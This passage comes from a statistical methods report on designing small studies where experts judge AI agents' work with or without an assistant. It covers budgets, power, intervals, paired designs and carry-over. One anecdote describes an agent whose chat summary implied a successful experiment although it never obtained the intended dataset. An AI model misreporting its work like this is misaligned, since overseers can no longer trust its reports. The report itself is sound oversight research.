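Giving the same episodes to both conditions raises $k$ from 1 to 2 and lowers the share from 75% to 60%. The budget then covers only 38 episodes but yields 76 judgments instead of 48, because scoring uses each reference verdict twice.

A fuller budget also includes agent runs and expert training. An agent run costs about $30, or 3% of the $960 an expert would charge for the task. Paying ten experts for four hours of training each costs $4,800. With these costs included, the budget covers 34 episodes if both conditions use the same ones. The reference verdicts, which establish the right answers, cost $26,400, more than half of the budget. The judgments cost $17,600 and the agent runs $1,000.

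| What the $50,000 has to cover | Judging ratio 0.27 | Judging ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments only | 192 judgments | 52 judgments |
| Judgments and three-expert reference verdicts, different episodes in each condition | 48 episodes, 48 judgments | 13 episodes, 13 judgments |
| Judgments and three-expert reference verdicts, same episodes in both conditions | 38 episodes, 76 judgments | 10 episodes, 20 judgments |
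| The same, plus agent runs and training | 34 episodes, 68 judgments | 9 episodes, 18 judgments |

Hiring cheaper judges saves little when reference verdicts make up most of the cost. In a sandwiching experiment, for example, non-expert judges paid $20 an hour would cost $43 per judgment if they worked as fast as the experts. With two judgments per episode, the reference verdicts would then account for 90% of the cost of judging and scoring.

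*OSReward* had three people label every trajectory independently, then reviewed disagreements and checked the hardest cases a second time, which took roughly 800 hours in total. At $120 an hour, this work would have cost $96,000, almost twice the budget in the example, before any judge had been tested. The real cost was presumably lower, since checking screenshots of an agent using a computer doesn't always require a specialist.

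As with planted defects, researchers can do without a panel if they build tasks whose answers they already know. Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) built the escape-room puzzles in *MAADBench* from small problems with verified answers, so a program could label every step of 5,200 agent records without human annotators. An expert's report on a company's finances can't be divided into small problems like these, so the method saves the most money on tasks that need little expert judgment.

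Reusing episodes from an earlier study saves the same money. If the episodes come with trusted reference verdicts, the $50,000 covers training and two judgments on each of 87 episodes, instead of 34. But Ma and colleagues point out that agent records go out of date as the underlying models change. Judges who are good at catching an older agent's mistakes may do worse on a newer agent, particularly if it no longer makes the obvious ones.

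## How large must a difference be before a small study can detect it?

With the example budget of $50,000, researchers could afford 24 episodes per condition if they paid experts for reference verdicts, and 96 if they didn't have to. Before spending the money, they can work out how large a difference between two conditions a study of either size could detect. They usually state this as the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that the study would find statistically significant with a given probability, conventionally 80%.

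Suppose each condition gets its own $n$ episodes and each episode gets one judgment. If the true accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the difference between them is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}.$$

The approximation holds near 50% accuracy, where each $p(1-p)$ is close to 0.25.

At the 5% level, researchers announce a difference when the one they observe is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push about half of the studies below that line. An estimate lands no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value 80% of the time, so the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still:

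$$\text{MDE} = (1.96 + 0.84)\,SE \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}.$$

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) uses the same value, 2.8. The table shows the formula's results and the probability of detecting two smaller differences.

| Episodes per condition | Standard error of the difference | Minimum detectable effect | Power if the true difference is 20 points | Power if it is 10 points |
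|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15.8 points | 44 points | 24% | 10% |
| 30 | 12.9 points | 36 points | 34% | 12% |
| 50 | 10.0 points | 28 points | 52% | 17% |
| 100 | 7.1 points | 20 points | 81% | 29% |
| 200 | 5.0 points | 14 points | 98% | 52% |

The two versions of the $50,000 study could detect differences of 40 and 20 points.

The sample size in the formula is the number of independent judgments. Judging the same episodes under both conditions can reduce the number needed, while using judges who differ in skill or splitting long tasks into related pieces can increase it. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) gives an example of the effect of related pieces from a test of grade-school math. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they were variants of only 10 templates.

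### Checking the formula exactly

The formula assumes that the observed difference follows a normal distribution, which is questionable with 20 right-or-wrong verdicts per condition. An exact calculation applies a significance test to every possible pair of results, from 0 and 0 correct up to 20 and 20, and adds up the probabilities of the significant pairs. The calculations here use Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions from small samples.

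With 20 episodes per condition and true accuracies of 50% and 94%, the exact power is 87%. It falls to 80% when the second accuracy is about 92%, so the minimum detectable effect is 42 points instead of 44. With 30 episodes per condition and accuracies of 50% and 86%, the power is 81%, almost exactly what the formula gives. This agreement is partly luck. The formula overstates the noise because verdicts vary less at 94% accuracy than at 50%, but Fisher's test is conservative in small samples, which lowers power by about as much as the reduced noise raises it.

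The formula gives impossible answers when unaided judges are already fairly good. If they are right 70% of the time, an assistant can add at most 30 points, but the formula gives 44 as the smallest detectable difference. With 20 episodes per condition, a perfect score with the assistant would differ significantly from the unaided score only if the unaided judges got 15 or fewer right. That happens 76% of the time, so the study has less than 80% power even when the assistant is flawless. With 10 episodes per condition, even the difference between coin flipping and perfect judgment is significant in only 62% of studies.

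In larger studies, the formula overstates the minimum detectable effect when accuracies are far from 50%. With 100 episodes per condition and unaided judges who are 75% accurate, using the actual values of $p(1-p)$ in the standard error gives about 15 points instead of 20.

### Compared with the effects of real oversight aids

In the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, a chat assistant raised accuracy by 18 points on exam questions and by 28 points on questions about a long story. With 80% power, detecting the first difference takes about 105 independent judgments per condition and detecting the second takes about 43, and the researchers had up to 400.

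The display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested on real agent runs was associated with a gain of about 4 points. A study would need roughly 1,700 judgments per condition to reliably detect a true gain of that size. At $259 each, the judgments alone would cost nearly $900,000 for two conditions.

Experts judging work in their own field will probably gain less from an assistant than Bowman and colleagues' participants did, because they start from a higher accuracy. A study with 24 episodes per condition could detect the effect of an assistant that raises accuracy from chance to 90%, but neither experiment provides evidence that such an assistant exists for long agent work.

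### How common small evaluations are

Researchers in language processing have faced the same problem. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card, Henderson and colleagues collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. In each comparison, people had rated the output of a new system and of its best competitor. In 69% of the comparisons, they rated 100 items or fewer, and the most common design had three ratings per item.

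Card and colleagues used simulation to find out how large a difference small rating studies can detect. They assumed a true difference, took realistic variation between items and between raters from several large rating datasets, generated thousands of artificial studies, and ran the planned significance test on each. Power is the share of these studies with a significant result in the right direction. With the amount of variation typical of most of the datasets, three raters and 100 items gave adequate power only if the true difference was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. With less variation, detecting a difference of 0.05 still took ten or more raters for each of 100 items.

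The same procedure works for oversight studies that don't fit the simple formula, such as one in which twelve people judge the same eight tasks. But its accuracy depends on the assumed variation, and Card and colleagues needed seven estimated quantities to simulate their rating studies.

Later audits suggest that evaluators still pay little attention to chance. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *SPHERE* (2025), a survey of research on human-AI systems, found more than 30 participants in only five of 39 papers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, includes items on how evaluators chose their sample size and which effects they could detect. Neither audit looked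 specifically at studies of expert judges, so the figures for those could be better or worse.

### What a significant result from a small study means

Low power makes studies miss real effects and overestimate the ones they detect. With 20 episodes per condition, the observed difference must be at least 31 points to be significant, since $1.96 \times 0.158 = 0.31$. If the assistant adds 10 points, every significant estimate in the right direction is at least three times the true effect.

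Gelman and Carlin give formulas for two such errors. Let $D$ be the true difference, taken as positive, $s$ its standard error, and $\Phi$ the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The power is

$$\text{power} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{s} - 1.96\right) + \Phi\!\left(-\frac{D}{s} - 1.96\right).$$

The second term is the probability of a significant result in the wrong direction. Dividing it by the power gives the Type S (sign) error rate, the share of significant results that have the wrong sign. The exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true difference.

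For a true gain of 10 points and 20 episodes per condition, $D/s$ is 0.63 and the power is about 10%. One in 20 significant results has the wrong sign, making the assistant appear to harm accuracy. The significant estimates average 38 points in absolute size, almost four times the true gain.

Small studies are even less reliable when the true effect is smaller. Gelman and Carlin examined a published claim that women's voting preferences differed by 17 points between phases of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Based on earlier research on how stable voting preferences are, they judged a true difference of 2 points to be at the high end of plausible. If the true difference were 2 points, the study would have 6% power. Its significant results would have the wrong sign 24% of the time and would average 9.7 times the true difference in size. A 4-point gain from an oversight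 aid, tested on 20 episodes per condition, has nearly the same ratio of effect to standard error, so its significant results would be about as misleading.

The exaggeration can also make later studies too small. If researchers take the 38-point estimate at face value when planning a replication, solving the formula for $n$ gives $3.92/0.38^2$, or 27 episodes per condition. Detecting the true 10-point difference would take about 390. Gelman and Carlin therefore recommend taking the assumed effect from outside the study, preferably from a review of earlier work, and trying a range of values. Earlier studies of oversight aids are few and small, so any value chosen now is a rough guess.

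The calculations have critics, including Gelman, who helped propose them. In *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016), he wrote that he wouldn't typically use them because he doesn't want to summarize results by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised by a similar remark from Gelman, since the original article recommends the calculations both before and after data collection. Gelman's objection is reasonable, because the exaggeration comes from selecting the significant results. If researchers published every estimate with its interval, the estimates would average out to the true difference. But a reader who sees only the studies that found a significant difference still needs the correction.

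### What a non-significant result means

When the true gain is 10 points, about nine out of ten studies with 20 episodes per condition find no significant difference, so finding none is almost no evidence that the assistant is useless. *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (2025) found no effect, but acknowledged that the assistant could have had a small effect that a study with so few students could not detect.

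Suppose judges get 12 of 20 right with the full trajectory and 12 of 20 right with only the final artifact. The standard error of the difference is 15.5 points, so the 95% interval for the change in accuracy from dropping the trajectory runs from a 30-point loss to a 30-point gain. Equal scores in a study this small are therefore weak grounds for dropping the trajectory to save reading time.

To support a claim that two conditions are practically equal, researchers can use an equivalence test. They first choose a margin $\delta$, the largest difference they are willing to ignore, and they have to do so before seeing the results. Then they test two hypotheses, that the true difference is $-\delta$ or lower and that it is $+\delta$ or higher. If they can reject both at the 5% level, they may claim that the conditions are equivalent within the margin. This amounts to checking that the 90% confidence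 interval lies entirely inside the margin:

$$-\delta < d - 1.645\,SE \quad\text{and}\quad d + 1.645\,SE < \delta,$$

where $d$ is the observed difference. The interval is 90% and not 95% because each of the two tests uses 5% on one side.

In the example, $d$ is zero and $1.645 \times 15.5$ is about 25 points, so the researchers could claim equivalence only within a margin of more than 25 points. That wouldn't justify dropping the trajectory. For 80% power near 50% accuracy, when the two conditions really are equal, the test needs

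$$n \approx \frac{0.5\,(1.645 + 1.28)^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{4.3}{\delta^2}$$

episodes per condition, or about 430 for a margin of 10 points.

Researchers who only want to know whether the cheaper way of judging is not much worse can run just one of the two tests, called a non-inferiority test. At the same margin, it needs about 310 episodes per condition. With either approach, showing that a cheap method is good enough can take more expert time than showing that an expensive one is better, because the savings usually justify only a small loss of accuracy.

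### Which interval to use with few verdicts

A confidence interval is more informative than the word "significant". The table compares the textbook interval (the normal approximation), Wilson's interval and two others for a judge who gets 12 of 20 verdicts right and for one who gets all 20 right.

| Method | 12 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 39% to 81% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 39% to 78% | 84% to 100% |
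| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 36% to 81% | 83% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 38% to 78% | 84% to 99.9% |

The normal-approximation confidence interval has zero width when every verdict is correct, because the estimated standard error is zero. But twenty correct verdicts don't prove that a judge never makes mistakes.

The exact interval contains every accuracy that a test wouldn't reject given the observed count, allowing 2.5% error on each side. It is guaranteed to contain the true accuracy in at least 95% of repeated studies, but it is often wider than necessary. The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, an assumption about which accuracies are plausible before the study. With a uniform prior, which treats all accuracies as equally likely, $x$ correct verdicts out of $n$ give a Beta$(1+x,\ 1+n-x)$ distribution for the accuracy, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

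Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared normal, Wilson and Bayesian intervals on simulated test results with 3 to 100 questions. Even at 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the right coverage at every size, and Bowyer et al. recommend either one. Their main simulation favors the Bayesian interval because the true accuracies came from the uniform distribution that this interval assumes. With mismatched distributions, the Bayesian interval's coverage was still generally no worse than the normal interval's.

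Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also chose Wilson's interval for a single pass rate after simulating samples of 15 to 100. He strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the study's own data, for samples smaller than 100. They were too narrow nearly everywhere in his simulations. His software reports no statistics below 15 items. That cutoff is partly a judgment call, but it would rule out many studies in which each judge sees a handful of long episodes.

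Comparing two separate groups of episodes needs an interval for the difference. Bowyer and colleagues found that the normal version again covers too little in small samples, and that intervals based on Fisher's test are too wide. They recommend a Bayesian interval, which is easy to compute by simulation: draw many plausible accuracies for each condition from its Beta distribution, subtract, and take the middle 95% of the differences. They also mention an older alternative, Newcombe's hybrid score interval, which combines the two Wilson intervals. If these run from $l_1$ to $u_1$ and from $l_2$ to $u_2$, the interval for $d = p_2 - p_1$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are now the observed accuracies, runs

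$$\text{from } d - \sqrt{(p_2 - l_2)^2 + (u_1 - p_1)^2} \ \text{ to } \ d + \sqrt{(u_2 - p_2)^2 + (p_1 - l_1)^2}.$$

For the judge who got 12 of 20 episodes right without an assistant and 15 of 20 with one, an interval with corrected coverage runs from a loss of 13 percentage points to a gain of 40, slightly narrower than the normal formula's interval. The correction can't make up for having only 20 episodes.

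### Graded scores instead of pass or fail

Scoring a verdict only as right or wrong discards some of what the judge knows. Suppose one judge gives a successful episode a 95% chance of having succeeded, and another gives it 55%. Both are right under pass-or-fail scoring. The Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, gives the first judge 0.0025 and the second 0.2025, where lower is better.

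The gain in power can be substantial. Suppose researchers score each judgment on a continuous scale, the scores follow a normal distribution, and an assistant raises the average by half a standard deviation. Comparing the averages with 80% power takes

$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2}{0.5^2} \approx 63$$

episodes per condition. If the researchers instead count a judgment as good when it scores above the unaided median, the share of good judgments rises from 50% to 69%, and detecting that takes about 100 episodes. Converting the scores to pass or fail therefore wastes more than a third of the expert hours.

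The saving shrinks if most scores are near the two ends of the scale, because they are then close to pass or fail already. It can also disappear if judges use the scale differently, for example if one gives 60 to work that another gives 80. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even 5 to 10 ratings per item were often too few for reliable tests when people rated subjective qualities such as toxicity. Whether a spreadsheet's totals are correct is much less subjective, but scores for a report's overall quality may have some of the same problem.

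Researchers also need to decide in advance what the graded score is for. A Brier score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than hesitant ones. With the new display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested, users were slightly more accurate but more confident in their wrong acceptances, so the display could look harmful on a Brier score. If users of the agent will simply accept or reject its work, accuracy is the outcome that matters to them, and the graded score can serve as a second, more sensitive measure.

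## How much does it help to judge the same episode under both conditions?

When each condition gets its own episodes, one condition may get more of the easy ones by chance. Suppose half of all episodes are easy, and an unaided judge is right on 80% of the easy episodes and 20% of the hard ones, for a true accuracy of 50%. With 20 episodes per condition, one condition could well receive 12 easy episodes and the other 8. Even if the assistant had no effect, the expected scores would then be 56% and 44%, a gap of 12 points.

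In a paired design, both conditions use the same 20 episodes, so the conditions no longer differ in which episodes they include. How much this helps depends on how strongly the two verdicts on each episode are correlated.

### What pairing removes

Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ be the standard deviations of the scores in the two conditions, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two scores on the same episode. With $n$ episodes, the variance of the average difference, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives for comparisons between language models, is

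$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{n}.$$

With separate episodes, the last term is zero. If the two standard deviations are equal, pairing multiplies the variance by $1-\rho$, which halves it at $\rho = 0.5$. Miller reports a one-third reduction in his example at that correlation, but his formula gives one half. When the standard deviations differ, the factor is $1 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2/(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)$, as *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance* (2025) shows for pairs of simulation runs. For accuracies between 50% and 70%, this is almost the same as $1-\rho$.

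Researchers get this benefit only if they use a paired analysis. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that treating the two sets of scores as unrelated counts the variation between easy and hard tasks twice.

Pairing removes the variation that comes from episode difficulty, but not the variation from judges' chance mistakes. In the example with easy and hard episodes, the variance of a single verdict is 0.25, and difficulty contributes 0.09 of it. If chance mistakes are independent between the two conditions and the assistant doesn't change the spread of difficulty, the correlation between the paired verdicts is 0.09/0.25, or 0.36. If the chance of a correct verdict instead varies evenly across episodes from 0 to 100%, the correlation is one third. If judges have the same chance of being right on every episode, the correlation is zero and pairing doesn't reduce the variance.

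Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the gain from pairing in 40 comparisons between AI models on a public leaderboard. In the median comparison, the unpaired analysis needed 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one, which corresponds to a correlation of a little over 0.5 between the two models' scores on the same question. There seems to be no comparable figure for experts judging long agent episodes.

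The correlation can even be negative, and Bowyer and colleagues note that pairing might then increase the variance. A negative correlation could arise if an assistant helps people on the episodes they find hard and misleads them on the ones they find easy.

### Discordant pairs and McNemar's test

With pass/fail verdicts, each episode in a paired design has one of four outcomes: both verdicts are right, both are wrong, only the aided verdict is right, or only the unaided verdict is right. Only the last two, called discordant pairs, provide evidence about which condition is better.

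McNemar's test uses this directly. Let $b$ be the number of episodes on which only the aided verdict is right and $c$ the number on which only the unaided verdict is right. If the assistant makes no difference, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, like a coin flip. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}},$$

and the difference is significant at the 5% level if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

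Suppose again that a judge gets 12 of 20 episodes right unaided and 15 of 20 right with an assistant, but now on the same 20 episodes. These totals could come from three discordant pairs that all favor the assistant, for a $z$ of 1.73, or from 13 discordant pairs split 8 to 5, for a $z$ of 0.83. The approximate 95% interval for the gain runs from −1 to 31 points in the first case and from −20 to 50 in the second. With separate episodes it was −14 to 44, so pairing widened the interval in the second case, where the verdicts are negatively correlated. The two accuracies alone don't determine the interval, so a paper should report all four counts.

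The normal approximation behind $z$ is doubtful when there are only a few discordant pairs. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the mid-p version of the test over the traditionally advised exact version, which calculates the probability from the binomial distribution. They found that the exact version misses too many real differences. In studies of 10 to 30 pairs, its false positive rate averaged 0.9%, against an allowed 5%. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value, and its false positive rate stayed within 5% in all 9,595 scenarios they calculated.

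One example is a study of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant. Two had overreactive airways before the transplant and eight had them after it. Seven children developed the condition and one lost it. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039, so the choice of test decides whether the result is significant at the 0.05 level. Researchers should choose the test before they see the data.

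### How many pairs a study needs

To plan a paired study, researchers need a guess at two rates. Let $p_{01}$ be the share of episodes on which only the aided verdict is right and $p_{10}$ the share on which only the unaided verdict is right. Their sum $\psi$ is the discordance, and their difference $d$ is the gain in accuracy. Connor's formula from 1987, which Zarathu's *mcnemar 2 sided* gives together with code, is

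$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.84\sqrt{\psi - d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

for 80% power at the 5% level.

Suppose judges are right 50% of the time unaided and 70% with the assistant. If each condition uses separate episodes, the corresponding formula for two proportions gives 93 episodes per condition. If each episode is judged under both conditions and the two verdicts are uncorrelated, only the aided one is right on $0.5 \times 0.7 = 35\%$ of episodes and only the unaided one on $0.5 \times 0.3 = 15\%$. The discordance is 50%, and the study needs 96 pairs. If the correlation between verdicts is 0.44, those shares fall to 25% and 5%. The gain is still 20 points, but the discordance is 30% and 57 pairs are enough.

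The table adds costs at $259 per judgment and $778 per reference verdict, the prices in the earlier budget.

| Design | Episodes | Judgments | Cost of judgments | Cost with reference verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate episodes | 186 | 186 | $48,200 | $192,800 |
| Same episodes, uncorrelated verdicts | 96 | 192 | $49,800 | $124,400 |
| Same episodes, 25% and 5% discordance | 57 | 114 | $29,500 | $73,900 |

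Pairing always reduces the number of episodes needed, because each one is used in both conditions, but it reduces the number of judgments only if the verdicts under the two conditions are correlated. When an answer key makes reference verdicts free and agent runs cost little, a paired study with uncorrelated verdicts is no cheaper than an unpaired one. When three experts have to establish every reference verdict, the same paired study costs about a third less than the unpaired one.

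A $50,000 study could detect a difference of 40 points with separate episodes. The same money buys 38 shared episodes, with which the study could detect about 32 points if the verdicts are uncorrelated and 24 points if the correlation is 0.44, though these are still large effects.

Researchers rarely know the discordance in advance, but the two accuracies limit it. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives the range, from the difference between the accuracies up to the value for independent verdicts, $p_1 + p_2 - 2p_1p_2$. For 50% and 70% that is 20% to 50%, or between 37 and 96 pairs. The lower end requires an assistant that never turns a right verdict into a wrong one. A negative correlation would push the discordance above the range. Researchers who would rather guess a correlation can convert it with

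$$\psi = p_1 + p_2 - 2p_1p_2 - 2\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Stata's command for these calculations, *power pairedproportions*, accepts either the two discordant rates or the two accuracies and their correlation. For a calculation by hand, *Some Practical Considerations and a Crude Formula for Estimating Sample Size* gives $n = 16pq(1-r)/d^2$, where $r$ is the correlation. With $p$ as the average accuracy and $q$ as $1-p$, the formula gives 96 pairs with no correlation and 54 with a correlation of 0.44, close to the 96 and 57 above.

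Kotawala warns that it is easy to misapply the factor $1-\rho$ in such shortcuts. The factor should multiply the variance of the difference, which includes the noise of both conditions. Applying it to the variance of one condition gives about half the required number of pairs. In his example, with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the mistake gives 515 pairs instead of 1,028.

### When the same judge sees the episode twice

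The two verdicts on an episode can come from the same judge or from different judges. Using the same judge cancels differences in skill and strictness between judges, as well as differences in difficulty between episodes. But a judge who found the wrong formula in a spreadsheet the first time will look for it the second time, with or without an assistant. This effect of the first judgment on the second is called carry-over.

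Carry-over distorts judging times more directly than it distorts accuracy. Suppose, as before, that an expert needs 49 minutes to learn a task and 60 minutes to judge the work. If every expert judges the episode first unaided and then with the assistant, the assistant will appear to save 49 minutes even if it is useless.

The usual remedy is counterbalancing, in which half of the judges start with one condition and half with the other. If a second look adds the same amount to accuracy in either order, the additions cancel, but they don't if carry-over is stronger in one direction. Suppose the assistant truly raises accuracy by 20 points. Judges who start unaided gain another 5 points on their second verdict from remembering the episode, so their measured effect is 25. Judges who start with the assistant remember what it pointed out, which adds 15 points to their unaided verdict, so their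 measured effect is 5. The average is 15, which is 5 points below the true effect. Researchers can check for this by comparing only the first verdicts, but that discards half of the judgments and loses the pairing.

A second remedy is a washout period, a gap long enough for judges to forget. Radiologists have long used both remedies because their studies often show the same scans to the same reader twice. In *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018) reviewed 110 such experiments, 68 of which were open to bias from memory. Of these, 22 counterbalanced the conditions and 15 always showed at least one of them in the same position. A gap between readings was more common, used in 46 experiments with a median length of 14 days.

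A two-week gap between verdicts may be too short for agent episodes. In earlier research that Haygood and colleagues describe, readers who had seen 20 to 40 images recognized them only slightly better than chance after a few minutes to a few days, and had no conscious memory of them after 50 days. Someone who has spent two hours working out why an agent's analysis is wrong will probably remember it longer than a reader remembers one of 40 images. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians*, which covers studies of clinicians with and without AI assistance, also notes that people remember difficult cases longest. Those studies used gaps from a few hours to two months, and the review cites a recommendation of at least two weeks. But a long gap lets judges' standards drift and gives them time to drop out, and an episode with only one of its two verdicts adds nothing to McNemar's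 test.

In *Dedicated computer-aided detection software for automated 3D breast ultrasound*, eight readers each judged every case with and without the software, in two sessions at least eight weeks apart. In each session, a reader used the software on half of the cases, so that neither condition always came second, and the researchers reshuffled the cases for every reader and session. In *Temporal subtraction CT with nonrigid image registration improves detection of bone metastases*, 18 readers judged all cases under one condition and then, more than 30 days later, under the other, with nine readers in each order. The first design balances the order within each reader, so a reader's improvement between sessions affects both conditions equally. In the second, improvement favors whichever condition a reader used second, and this effect cancels only when the two groups are combined.

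### When different judges see it once each

If two different judges give the two verdicts, neither has seen the episode before, but the difference between the verdicts also reflects differences between the judges. If one expert judges every episode with the assistant and another judges every episode without it, nobody can tell whether the assistant or the choice of expert caused a difference in verdicts.

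Researchers can solve this with a Latin square, an arrangement in which every condition occurs once in each row and once in each column. For two conditions, they split the judges into two groups and the episodes into two sets:

| | Episode set A | Episode set B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge group 1 | Unaided | With assistant |
| Judge group 2 | With assistant | Unaided |

Suppose the assistant adds 20 points, and group 1 is 10 points more accurate than group 2. On set A, the less accurate group has the assistant, and the measured gain is 10 points. On set B, the more accurate group has it, and the measured gain is 30. The average is 20, the true value. With three conditions, the same idea takes three groups and three sets. (Radiologists' paired split-plot designs repeat the arrangement in separate blocks of judges and cases.)

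The square leaves open which condition each judge sees first. Judges get faster with practice, so half of each group should start with the assistant and half without it, which makes four sequences for two conditions. Learning can also carry over between episodes. A judge who has watched an assistant check every total in a spreadsheet may start doing so unaided, which would make the assistant look less useful than it is. The only way to avoid this is to keep each judge in one condition, but then differences between judges no longer cancel.

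Verdicts from two different judges also correlate less than two verdicts from the same judge. They correlate because some episodes are harder for everyone, but not because of one person's blind spots. If difficulty varies evenly from 0 to 100% and is the only source of correlation, the correlation is one third, and detecting a rise from 50% to 70% takes about 66 pairs, which is more than 57 but still well below 96.

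### Recording an unaided verdict first

In a third arrangement, a judge records an unaided verdict, then immediately gets the assistant and records another. Haygood and colleagues found this design in 22 of their 110 experiments and didn't count memory as a source of bias there, because the design deliberately makes the first reading available. If the first verdict takes 109 minutes and the second look takes 30 more, getting both verdicts on an episode takes 139 minutes, compared with 218 for two separate full gradings.

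The weakness of judging the same episode under both conditions is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already given. Suppose that, for the assistant that produces 25% and 5% discordance, judges who would otherwise have changed their verdict keep their original verdict half of the time. The rates fall to 12.5% and 2.5%, and the measured gain falls from 20 points to 10. Detecting that gain takes 116 pairs instead of 57, even though the two verdicts are more strongly correlated.

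When judges get the assistant only on their second look, it can also appear better than it is, because they have had more time. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a study of mammograms in which the aided reading always came second, argues that this wasn't a major bias, because reading was fast and recalling an image doesn't imply a change in accuracy. That argument is weaker for long agent episodes, where a judge given another half hour may open a file they had skipped. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* used the same order for six radiologists reading chest X-rays, and acknowledges that it didn't control for repeated exposure. One way to control for it is to give judges a second look without the assistant on some episodes. The assistant's effect is then the improvement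 beyond what a second look alone brings.

Even without these biases, the arrangement measures the effect of an assistant that people consult after making up their minds. An assistant that is open from the start may have a different effect. *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* treated the two as separate conditions. Its experienced readers interpreted scans of the colon unaided, with the software's marks visible throughout, and with the software as a second reader, in three batches at least a month apart. A study of agent oversight should use the arrangement that matches how people will work with the assistant.

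### Two small studies of tools for reading agent runs

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) compared a new display of agent trajectories with an ordinary dashboard. An agent attempted each of two tasks twice, training an image classifier and improving a prompt for medical questions, and each run took 19 to 40 minutes. Eight participants each read one run from each task, one in AgentGUI and the other in the dashboard, and answered 14 or 15 questions about each run. Four of them used AgentGUI first. Two people read each run in AgentGUI, and two others read it in the dashboard.

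Participants answered 93% of the questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard (p = 0.031). They took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 (p = 0.023). Zhao and colleagues calculated one difference per participant instead of treating the more than 200 answers as independent. They then asked how often an average difference at least as large would occur if the interface labels were arbitrary. Each of the eight differences can be positive or negative, which makes 256 combinations. For accuracy, 8 of the 256 were at least as extreme as the real one, which gives p = 8/256 = 0.031. With five participants, the smallest possible p-value would have been 2/32, or 0.06, so no result could have been significant at the 0.05 level.

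The difference in accuracy depends partly on one score of 50% with the dashboard. Without that score, the dashboard average would be about 84%. The quiz asked participants to find information in a run, such as how the agent had spent its time, and told them where to look, which is easier than deciding whether the work is right. Since there were only four runs, all by the same agent, the p-values reflect differences between people and give little reason to expect the same gain on other agents' runs.

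Suh and colleagues also counterbalanced the order of the two interfaces in their study of Atlas. Each of the 14 participants had submitted two research goals, and the agent carried out one run per goal, 28 in all. Participants used both interfaces but reviewed a different run in each, so the comparison also includes differences between the runs, as Suh and colleagues acknowledge.

Thirteen of the 14 participants reported a lower workload with Atlas (median 8.8 against 12.0 on a 20-point scale, p = 0.0004). They also rated it higher for understanding what the agent had decided and why. These ratings are opinions from people who knew which tool was new, and the researchers say their study doesn't establish better verification. They found no effect of interface order, but with 14 people they could only have detected a large one. One case hints that the tool could change verdicts. Six participants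 used Atlas in their own work afterwards, and one of them, who had concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, saw in the trajectory that the agent had never obtained the intended dataset.

Samples of this size can detect differences in times and ratings that are large compared with how much people vary in their response to the tool. By the usual formula, a paired study has 80% power to detect an average difference of $2.8/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations of the individual differences. That is about 1.0 for eight people and 0.75 for 14, and somewhat more with the correction for small samples. These samples are too small to detect differences in pass/fail accuracy. If each of the 14 people had given one verdict per condition, about four of the pairs would have been discordant at a rate of 30%. Even if all four had favored Atlas, the mid-p value would have been 0.06.

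## Should a fixed budget buy more episodes or more judges per episode?

A budget for 60 judgments can cover 60 episodes with one judge each, or 20 episodes with three judges each. Adding episodes makes the result depend less on which ones the researchers picked, while adding judges makes each episode's score depend less on who judged it. The better choice depends on how much episodes and judges vary and on what each costs.

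### The allocation formula

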